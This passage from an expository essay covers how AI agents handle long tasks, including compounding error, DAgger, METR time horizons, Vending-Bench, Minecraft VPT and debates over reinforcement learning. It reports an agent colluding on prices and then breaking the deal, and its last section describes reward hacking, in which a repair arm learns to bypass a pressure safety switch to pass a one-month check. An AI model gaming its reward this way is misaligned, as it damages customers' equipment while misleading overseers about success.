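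Research is especially ill-defined because even the question may change along the way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports that agents did the engineering for open-ended research but that the original authors rejected the results. The agents' failure seems to have been mainly in deciding what was worth doing. The rejection alone doesn't establish this, however, because a researcher may also reject a well-chosen experiment that was carelessly analysed.

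Checking the result can make up for a bad first choice if the check is easy. A harness could solve Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle this way, even though, as they write, no software added afterwards can extract a plan that a model never learned. It would let the model guess a path, compare the last point with the goal, and try again if they differed. With five paths to choose from, at least one of ten random guesses would be right 89% of the time. The owner's question has no such check. A report that wrongly gives the mild winter as the cause reaches a conclusion, and so does a correct one, so the harness can't tell them apart until someone has decided what would count as an answer and how to test it.

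## Staying on course in long tasks

Even with a good plan, an agent can go off course in a long task, because each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next one. The heat pump technician's notes describe machines in the states he left them in. If the arm overtightens a valve that he would have tightened correctly, it may cause a leak that appears nowhere in the notes. The model has learned nothing about such leaks, so it is more likely to make a second mistake, which takes the machine even further from the states in the notes. Researchers call this *compounding error*. Unlike self-delusion, it can happen even when the model has all the information the technician had.

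### How a small error grows

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of a task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and let J be a policy's expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the T steps, in the situations that the *expert* meets. Then

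J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Until the imitator first departs from the expert's choices, it meets the same situations the expert would, so its chance of first departing at a given step is at most its error rate at that step. Adding these chances over all the steps gives a probability of at most Tε that it ever departs. If it never departs, its total cost equals the expert's, and if it does, the total is at most T higher, because the cost of each step is at most 1. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T.

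With an average error of 0.001 per step, the bound is 10 for 100 steps and 40 for 200. A policy can reach this bound. If the arm errs only on the first step, and does so in 10% of 100-step jobs, its average error is 0.001 per step. If that first error ruins all 100 steps, the expected number of extra ruined steps is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the errors are spread evenly and the arm still can't recover, the expected number is about 4.9, because a late error has fewer steps left to ruin.

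### Practising on one's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed training the learner on the situations its own actions lead to. Their method, DAgger (for *dataset aggregation*), starts by training a policy on the expert's recorded runs. The policy then performs the task, and the expert says what he would have done in each situation the policy reached. DAgger adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. To use this method, the heat pump firm would have to send its technician along with the arm, as it would to correct self-delusion.

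For the corresponding bound, let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that the *learner* meets. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

We can prove this by having the learner perform the first t steps of a job and the expert perform the rest. Raising t from 0 to T hands the whole job from the expert to the learner, one step at a time. Each handover changes the total loss only if the learner errs on that step, and then adds at most u. Over T steps, the additions come to at most uTε.

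If the expert can always repair a mistake for a penalty of 1, then u = 1, and the bound for 100 steps with an error of 0.001 is 0.1 instead of 10. But if a single mistake ruins the whole job, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again. So training an arm on its own mistakes would help much more if it sometimes removes the wrong panel than if it sometimes cracks the heat exchanger.

The comparison between 10 and 0.1 also uses the same number for two different error rates. An arm that errs on 0.1% of steps in the technician's jobs may err far more often in jobs it does itself. DAgger is designed to reduce this second rate. It guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The constant could be larger than 0.1, though further rounds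 would shrink it.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. The learner steered by a simple formula based on the colours in a small version of the image. When it trained only on a person's laps, more laps didn't improve it, because they were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, each one lap long, it never fell off the track.

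In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The imitator sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because the expert had never been in that position. DAgger added such positions to the training data, and the imitator eventually got past the obstacles.

The gain was much smaller in a third test, which involved reading handwritten words letter by letter. Using the previous letter as a clue raised accuracy from 82% to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. A wrong guess does little damage here, because the learner still sees an image of the next letter.

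### When length stops mattering

The T²ε bound holds the error per step fixed while the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of recorded jobs fixed and ask how much the trained imitator loses. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

return(expert) − return(imitator) ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among, and n is the number of recorded jobs. With a million policies, 10,000 jobs, a maximum reward of 1 and δ = 0.01, the imitator loses at most 0.015. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula, so if the firm gives a reward of 1 for a machine that still runs a month later, training on 1,000-step jobs takes no more recorded jobs than training on ten-step jobs. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T,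 and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

This depends on log loss, which adds up over a whole job. Minimizing it selects the policy that gives the recorded jobs the highest probability, and longer jobs provide more evidence for choosing between policies. Foster and colleagues use this to bound the probability that the imitator and the expert ever disagree during a job. That probability is the same in the imitator's jobs as in the expert's, because the two meet the same situations until they first disagree. The imitator may never recover after that, but it can lose no more than R.

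The proof requires the set of available policies, Π, to include the expert's own. Task length also matters again if the policy uses a separate rule for every step, because ln|Π| then grows with the number of steps, T. Transformers avoid this by using the same weights at every step. Experts who vary their choices at random are harder to imitate. With such experts, if every step earns a reward, the number of jobs needed to keep the total loss below a fixed amount can grow with T², even for methods that consult the expert during training.

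Foster and colleagues trained models to imitate a simulated walking figure and a player of the Atari game Beamrider, and the loss did not grow with the length of the task. Each model had the same architecture as the expert it imitated, so it could represent the expert's policy. In another task, a model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Its loss increased with the length of the string because longer strings needed a more complex expert, which made the learning problem harder.

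### When no available model matches the expert

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the set of available policies doesn't include the expert's, minimizing log loss can select a policy that gets worse as the task gets longer, even though a much better one is available.

Suppose the technician's jobs each take 100 steps, and the firm can choose between two models. Model A predicts him perfectly in 99% of jobs. In the other 1%, which involve an unusual make, it gives each of his actions a probability of 0.01. Model B gives each of his actions a probability of 0.97 in every job.

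| | Average log loss per job | Jobs in which it does exactly what he would |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01 × 100 × 4.61 = 4.6 | 99% |
| Model B | 100 × 0.030 = 3.0 | 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5% |

B has the lower log loss because A gives very low probability to what the technician does on the unusual make. For ten-step jobs, both losses are a tenth as large, so B's is still lower, but B then follows the technician from start to finish in 74% of jobs. A does so in 99% of jobs at either length. If a third model matched the technician exactly, its loss would be zero and training would select it.

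Rohatgi and colleagues measure how far a policy's jobs are from the expert's with the *squared Hellinger distance*, which is zero when both produce the same jobs with the same probabilities. They prove that the policy chosen by log loss can be about T times as far from the expert as the best available policy. A statistical method that compares whole jobs avoids this growth with T, so the recorded data contain enough information to do better, but the method is impractical to compute. They also show that no efficient algorithm can eliminate the growth for one simple class of language models, assuming that a standard cryptographic problem is hard.

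They also prove that this growth can occur with any method that adds up separate losses for each step, including some that query the expert during training. This is a worst-case result. The proof uses policies that, unlike a transformer, have a separate rule for each step, and the best policy in its example differs from the expert by only 2⁻ᵀ.

The disagreement about compounding error therefore depends on whether the available policies include the expert's. They may not if the model is too simple, or if the expert uses information the model doesn't receive. Both were true with Mario, where a simple classifier imitated a planner that had access to the game's internal state. The failures Ross and colleagues reported are thus compatible with Foster and colleagues' theorem.

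Language models probably don't match their sources exactly either. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a model with limited capacity that has to represent all the text on the internet. An approximate match can be enough, since Foster and colleagues still get a bound without T if some available policy is close to the expert by a stricter measure. That measure severely penalizes giving too little probability to something the expert does, so model A would fail it. How close large language models come has to be measured, since it can't be derived from the T²ε bound.

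### A long sum

Compounding error is often given a simpler form. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the longest task that it completes with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the task can be 693 steps long, and at 99.99% it can be 6,931. Improvements that look negligible on a test of single steps can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

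The researchers then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model only had to work out the next sum, because the words gave it the plan and the dictionary contained all the knowledge it needed.

They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 chat models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on this task, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have given a wrong total. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no more knowledge than the smaller ones had.

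The models also became less accurate as they went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so this decline isn't just an old mistake carried forward. To find the cause, they replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Larger models were no less prone to it.

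This differs from the arm's trouble with a leak it has never seen, because the earlier mistake doesn't make the next step harder. Adding 17 to a wrong total of 212 is as easy as adding it to the right total of 195. Sinha and colleagues suspect that training in prediction causes the further errors. If a bookkeeper's page is full of mistakes, the next line probably contains one too, and a good predictor of the page should expect it. Their experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The errors might also have made the model less sure of what the task was, and chat models have had other training besides prediction.

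Sinha and colleagues report that models trained to reason in writing before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes in their history. Reasoning also let them complete many more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without it, while R1, the reasoning version, completed over 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best. These results are from September 2025, and developers have since replaced both models.

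### Managing a project

Adding up a list only requires accuracy and remembering the total. Managing a project requires more. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a faulty control board, and the manager of the heat pump firm asks the office assistant to get it replaced in 40 customers' machines by October. Each email and booking is easy, but someone has to manage the whole project.

| What the assistant has to do | How it could fail |
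|---|---|
| Keep the goal | It starts selling maintenance contracts to the 40 customers |
| Track the state of the work | It books a second visit to a house that already has a new board |
| Revise the plan | The boards arrive late, and it sends technicians without them |
| Recover from mistakes | It learns that one house got the wrong board and does nothing |
| Know when the work is done | It stops once it has ordered 40 boards |

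Training on records of such projects may teach a model less about managing them than it seems to, because under teacher forcing the model predicts each entry from the real entries before it. If a clerk's log says "30 of 40 replaced", a model can predict "31 of 40" for the next visit without checking which houses are left. But when the assistant keeps its own log, an error in the count stays there until the assistant notices it. Because the clerk kept to the recall, the log also gives a model little practice in returning to a goal after drifting from it.

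Some records do contain such practice. A clerk might write, "Recounted: the Patels' board never went in, so 29." To predict this entry, a model has to detect that an earlier one conflicts with the technicians' reports.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents that perform long tasks. It distinguishes between the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can read at once, and a system's memory between steps or sessions. An assistant could manage the recall with a short context if its harness, the software around the model, kept a good list of the 40 houses. An assistant with room for every email could still lose track of which houses were finished. The paper reports that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete, so a failure in a long task may come from the harness.

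### Early commitments

An agent that picks whatever looks best at each step may commit too early. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for a model to choose which links to follow through a network of facts to answer a question. For example, to find the birthplace of a film's director, the model would go from the film to the director and then to the town. Every network contained a path to the answer. All three methods used the same model and the same scoring of individual links. One took the link with the best score, another kept several high-scoring paths open, and a third looked ahead to see where each link led.

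All three methods did worse as the required path grew longer, but looking ahead declined most slowly. The other two often chose links that scored well but led nowhere useful. As in the path-star puzzle, the first choice mattered most. The differences between the methods disappeared when the experimenters forced a correct first step, and every method failed when they forced a misleading one. Looking ahead often recovered from an early error, while the methods that relied on immediate scores rarely did.

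Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing actions by their immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad. If action *a* scores higher than action *b*, one can build a world in which *a* leads to nothing and *b* leads to a reward as large as one likes. Keeping more paths open doesn't solve the problem, because a world can contain enough high-scoring dead ends to displace the right path.

They conclude that reasoning isn't planning, but their proof only covers choosing actions by a score that needn't reflect later results. If the score were the expected total reward after each action, choosing the best-scoring action at every step would be the ideal policy. The probabilities from a model that predicts experts' actions fall between these two cases. The technician tests the capacitor early because of what he can do once he knows the result, so the model's high probability for this test reflects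 some of his foresight. A model can also consider later consequences in its written reasoning.

The proposed remedy, FLARE, simulates the results of each action, chooses the next one accordingly, and plans again after taking it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, often did better with FLARE than the much larger GPT-4o did with ordinary reasoning. But FLARE could look ahead because the network and the scores were fully known, whereas the office assistant can't look up whether a supplier will deliver on time.

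### A year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can manage a simulated business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a simulated year and involves many millions of tokens. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some deliveries arrive late or never, and customers demand refunds. The score is how much money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs.

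Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year. It also said that models were getting better at staying coherent but still lacked some of the analytical skill needed for the highest scores. The final balance doesn't distinguish between these two abilities, because an agent that keeps excellent records but overpays for stock could end up with as much money as one that negotiates well but forgets its orders. The test also ends on a fixed date, so the agent never has to decide that its work is finished.

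Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported on a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. This can't be compared directly with the $63,000, because competitors can take each other's customers and force prices down. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it. It may have lost track of its own plan, but it could equally have done this deliberately to win customers.

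An agent running a real vending kiosk has to deal with people who want things from it. Futurism describes an experiment in a newspaper's offices in which one AI agent ran a kiosk and another acted as chief executive. The business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Each purchase may have been a reasonable response to somebody's request, but an agent keeping track of its money and purpose should have refused most of them. This is an anecdote about older models, and Futurism regarded Claude Opus 4.6's later results in the simulation as a major improvement.

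### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is METR's *time horizon*. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then estimates the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a model has a 50% success rate.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
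| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which reports that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Two months later, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

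The time horizons in this series are now too long for its tasks to measure reliably. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and said the figures were not robust. *The Horizon Gap* says that researchers also dispute whether the measure is comparable between generations of models and whether it applies to messier work outside benchmarks.

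A model with a 16-hour horizon also can't necessarily be left alone for 16 hours. It fails half the time on tasks that take a person that long, and it may work much faster than a person. Under Sinha and colleagues' formula, which assumes a constant chance of error and no corrections, the horizon for 80% success is about a third as long, or five hours. For 99% success it is about 14 minutes. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements, since the chance of error isn't constant and agents correct some of their errors. But a firm that needs nearly every job to succeed should expect to rely on a model only for tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

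Neither Vending-Bench nor METR's series measures what prediction alone can do, because the recent models in both have had a great deal of outcome training and work in harnesses that supply tools and often memory. Separating these contributions would require testing a base model, and then the same model after outcome training, on the same tasks in the same harness.

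## What training on results changes

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) made a before-and-after comparison of this kind using the video game Minecraft instead of text. The researchers first trained a model to predict what players would do next, then trained it further on the results of its own play.

### Learning Minecraft from videos

Online videos show the screen but not which keys the player pressed. So the researchers recorded almost 2,000 hours of play, along with the players' key presses and mouse movements, and trained a network to predict each action from the frames before and after it. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video. The main model then learned to predict each labelled action from the earlier frames alone, with log loss as its score.

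When this predictor played by itself for an hour at a time, it chopped down trees, cut the logs into planks, and made crafting tables, which players need for most tools, but it got no further. It made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the people the researchers had hired. After further training to imitate people building a simple house, it got as far as making stone tools.

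For the outcome training, Baker and colleagues chose a much harder goal, making a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes. The model played about 1.3 million ten-minute games and received a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe.

| Training | How far the model got |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a random start | Almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
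| Imitation of the online videos | A few crafting tables |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Imitation, more imitation of early play, then reinforcement learning | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

The last model also made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%. People with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of games, found diamonds in 15%, and made the diamond pickaxe in 12%.

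Reinforcement learning failed from a random start because the player did nothing that earned a reward. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even when the player already faces the tree. If a random player attacks half the time, the chance of 60 attacks in a row is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Imitation made such sequences common enough for training to reinforce them.

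The comparison is mostly well controlled, but it overstates the predictor's shortcomings. The predictor took only earlier frames as input, so nobody could tell it to look for diamonds, and many of the players it imitated were doing something else. So part of the improvement came from giving the model a goal. Baker and colleagues had also broken the task into steps for the model by rewarding each item in turn.

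The researchers found signs that the model had learned more from prediction than it showed in play. Its unaided play stopped improving a third of the way through the training on videos, yet later versions still did better after the same extra training to imitate house-building. The videos also showed people smelting iron, though the model never reached that stage by itself. To keep it from forgetting such skills while it was still learning to chop wood, the researchers added a penalty based on the KL divergence between its current policy and the original predictor. Without this penalty, the model never got past crafting tables.

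### From a scored attempt to a changed model

For language models, the usual method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A program called a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the heat pump firm has a test bench with a compressor that hums, and the arm attempts the repair eight times. In three attempts it measures the winding before it replaces anything, and two of these end with a running machine. In the other five it replaces a part immediately, and all five fail. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with this average, so a success counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25. Leaving out refinements, the two kinds of training then change the model as follows:

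- prediction: change ∝ gradient of log P(recorded actions);
- outcome training: change ∝ sum over the model's attempts of (reward − average reward) × gradient of log P(actions in that attempt).

The gradient here is the direction of change that makes the actions more likely. Prediction always moves the model towards the recorded actions, while outcome training moves it towards its own actions when they did better than average and away from them when they did worse. The three attempts that measured the winding add up to 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = +1.25, and the five that replaced a part immediately add up to 5 × −0.25 = −1.25, so the arm will measure more often. The verifier checked only whether the machine ran, so nobody had to know that measuring was a good idea.

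The method is crude because every action in an attempt gets the same credit. The third measurement was as sensible as the other two, but the repair then failed for some other reason, so the update from that attempt made measuring less likely. Over many attempts such accidents tend to cancel out. But if all eight attempts fail, each result equals the average and the model learns nothing. Douglas and colleagues' theorem, that retraining an agent on its own successes leads to an optimal policy, likewise requires every action to have a nonzero probability at the start.

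### What the reward covers

This training supplies several of the incentives that a fixed record lacks. The arm has to continue from whatever state it has put the machine in, so a needless removal that leads to failure lowers its score. It also practises on its own mistakes, and it scores higher when it notices and repairs them. DAgger needed an expert to label such situations, but outcome training needs only the score. Outcome training also rewards exploration within an attempt. In the game with four boxes, for example, it will favour peeking as long as the model sometimes peeks.

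Goal initiation is different, because whoever sets the reward chooses the goal. If the firm rewards its office assistant for each report filed correctly, the assistant gets no reward for spending an afternoon looking into customers who heat empty rooms. The firm could reward savings on customers' electricity bills, but that would be the firm's goal. It could also use a very broad reward, such as its profit for the year. The assistant would then benefit from noticing opportunities nobody had mentioned, and an observer might credit it with initiative, though each project would be a subgoal of making money.

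Whether outcome training teaches a model to handle ill-defined work depends on the training tasks. If every task comes with a complete brief, a clarifying question only uses up a turn, so training will make such questions rarer. If half the briefs are ambiguous and a simulated customer answers questions, success will often depend on asking.

The choice of training tasks can greatly affect how well a model solves math problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of existing problems, joined so that one depended on the other, then tested the models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 69.4% of the chains, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original, separate problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

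Training on results also requires a way to score them. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability", because reinforcement learning's recent successes rely heavily on tasks with objective answers that a program can check. No program can check an answer to "find out why sales fell". Human judges of freelance projects for the Remote Labor Index agreed with one another, but training may require millions of judgements.

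### New ability or better use of an old one?

In Minecraft, outcome training led to items that the predictor never made. Researchers disagree about whether it also gives language models new abilities or only makes them use the ones they have more reliably. Most of them approach the question with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

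pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 2%. After training on results, it solves the first on 90% of attempts but never solves the second.

| | pass@1, averaged over both problems | pass@256, averaged over both problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 99.7% |
| After outcome training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who gets one attempt, but it can solve only one of the two problems, while the base model can solve both.

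Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better at small k, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models find solutions more efficiently but leaves their abilities limited by those of the base model.

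A model given enough attempts will guess some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics. The base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and on 24 of them it had reasoned correctly at least once. In programming, guessing is nearly impossible because the code has to pass every test.

They also tested *distillation*, in which a model learns to predict the written reasoning of a stronger model. This raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k. Distillation trains a model to predict a fixed record, so in this comparison predicting a better record expanded what the model could do, while outcome training did not.

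*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning after training a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks.

### Tasks at the edge of a model's ability

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tried to reconcile the two results by controlling all of the models' training data. They trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems that took two to ten operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

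On problems of up to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On longer problems, it did raise pass@128 when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations did not produce these gains, because the base model almost never solved one. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time.

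The subject matter of the problems had a similar effect. When problems about a given setting made up none or only 0.1% of the original training, reinforcement learning didn't carry the model's skills over to that setting. When they made up 1%, it did, even for the longest problems. In both cases, the model first had to learn a little from prediction. This helps explain why Yue and colleagues saw no expansion on standard mathematics, which web text covers thoroughly, but experiments using artificial problems and models with 100 million parameters can't prove that it is the whole explanation.

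*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new solutions by making a model more accurate at the individual steps. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy per step to 90%, it will solve the long problem on about 4% of attempts, and almost certainly at least once in 256. Training has then put the complete solution within practical reach, although the base model could already perform each step. One can describe this as drawing out an old ability or as adding a new one, but the distinction matters little to a firm that needs the problem solved.

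The example also weakens one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They found that base models assign a high probability to the solutions that trained models write, and inferred that these solutions were already available to the base models. But their measure, *perplexity*, averages over the words of a solution. A chain of 30 plausible steps scores well even if the base model would almost never get all 30 right. Their counts of solved problems don't depend on this measure and are stronger evidence.

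*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers, to study which combinations of steps a model learns. It represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, including some that needed trees of a new shape. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on some deep, lopsided ones.

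### Knowing when

A third position is that base models already have the individual skills, and outcome training teaches them when to use each one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by controlling from outside when a base model used each skill.

The experimenters first sorted the sentences that trained models write while reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that makes it write such sentences. They then had the base model solve mathematics problems. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next word, the experimenters used the trained model's internal state to determine which type of sentence was due, and pushed the base model in the direction for that type.

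With models trained purely by reinforcement learning, intervening on only about 5 to 12% of words recovered about 76% of the difference in performance. With distilled models, the intervention recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

This fits Yue and colleagues' results well, but it doesn't make the contribution of outcome training small. An apprentice who can measure a winding but never thinks to do it when a compressor hums can't yet do the technician's job. The hybrid also ran the trained model at every word, so the base model was far from solving the problems on its own. And all four models trained purely by reinforcement learning came from one family and were tested only on mathematics.

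### Tasks with many turns

An agent with tools may have more to learn from outcome training than a model solving a mathematics problem, because the agent receives a response to every action while the model gets no new information after it starts to write. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with imitation on questions that required searching a set of paragraphs. For the hardest kind, the agent had to use the result of the first search to work out what to search for next. Both methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter chat model and used the same 200 training questions.

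| Model | Questions solved at least once in 64 attempts, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 77 |
| After imitation of expert searches | 73 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues take the 81 as evidence that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do. The model trained this way solved five questions that the starting model didn't and failed one that the starting model had solved. This is weak evidence, because the same model also gained three and lost three on mathematics problems that its training hadn't covered. The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is harder to attribute to chance, since the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the one trained by imitation didn't, and the reverse was true of only one.

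The researchers had built the expert searches from notes on which paragraphs contained the answer. An expert who knows where the answer is has no reason to try a search that might fail, which may be why imitation did harm here. After imitation, the model tried an average of 15 different search sequences per question, down from 40. Reinforcement learning raised the number slightly, from 40 to 46.

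Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, examined individual actions to find the source of such gains. On four benchmarks, including writing code and querying databases, agents trained by reinforcement learning kept outperforming the models they started from as the number of attempts grew. But when agents had few turns to finish, their advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed.

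In two of the tasks, the researchers could measure how good a single action was. They put both models in the same situation, sampled 16 actions from each, and compared the averages. They then inserted a wrong action and repeated the test right after it.

| Share of situations in which the trained model chose better | Programming | Frozen lake (a grid game) |
|---|---|---|
| All situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
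| Just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |

So the trained model's typical action was slightly worse than the starting model's, and its advantage came from recovering after errors. When both models continued from the same situations after an error, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks and the starting model completed 22.9%.

Ordinary actions get worse because of how the reward works. An agent that gets full marks for a program that works on the eighth try loses no reward by being careless on the first. During training for the programming task, the reward for whole attempts rose while the average quality of single steps fell. This matters little where mistakes are easy to fix, but a robot arm that acted as carelessly might crack a heat exchanger. Zhu and colleagues suggest varying the number of turns allowed during training, and report that this improved results at every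 turn limit and reduced the decline.

### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton say they think learning from results will eventually matter far more than learning from people. They predict that "incredible new capabilities will arise" once AI systems learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. They expect these systems to learn from long streams of experience instead of short exchanges, and to act in the world as well as talk. Rewards would come from what happens in the world instead of from people judging the systems' actions in advance, and the systems may reason differently from people.

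A record of human work contains only what people have already tried, while an agent that acts can produce data about anything it is able to try. As the agent improves, it reaches situations it could not have learned from before. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player this way. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton say the era of experience began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after learning through continual interaction with a proof-checking program.

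Yue and colleagues' results don't refute this. Most of their models answered self-contained questions, and they suggest that the lack of interaction over many turns may be why the models discovered nothing new. The experiments with agents offer some support for that explanation, but they were small.

The argument is weaker on rewards. A board game has a winner and a proof checker accepts or rejects, but the heat pump firm would have to build its reward from measurements such as room temperature, electricity use and repeat visits. These can conflict, because a cold house uses little electricity. Silver and Sutton propose that people set a high-level objective and the system learns which measurements to combine to serve it. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain which observations should become rewards, which should prevail when two conflict, or how later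 evidence should revise what the system has learned.

### Satisfying the scorer

Training on results replaces log loss with a measure of success, but a model can score well on that measure without doing the task.

The firm's reward is 1 if the heat pump still runs a month later. Heat pumps have a switch that stops the compressor when the pressure gets dangerously high. Suppose a proper repair keeps the machine running for a month in 80% of cases, and bypassing the switch keeps it running that long in 95%, although the compressor then burns out within a year. Training on this reward will teach the arm to bypass the switch. The technician never did this, so a good predictor of his notes would give it almost no probability. But if the arm starts with a one in a thousand chance of trying it, 10,000 attempts on a test bench will include about ten bypasses for training to reinforce.

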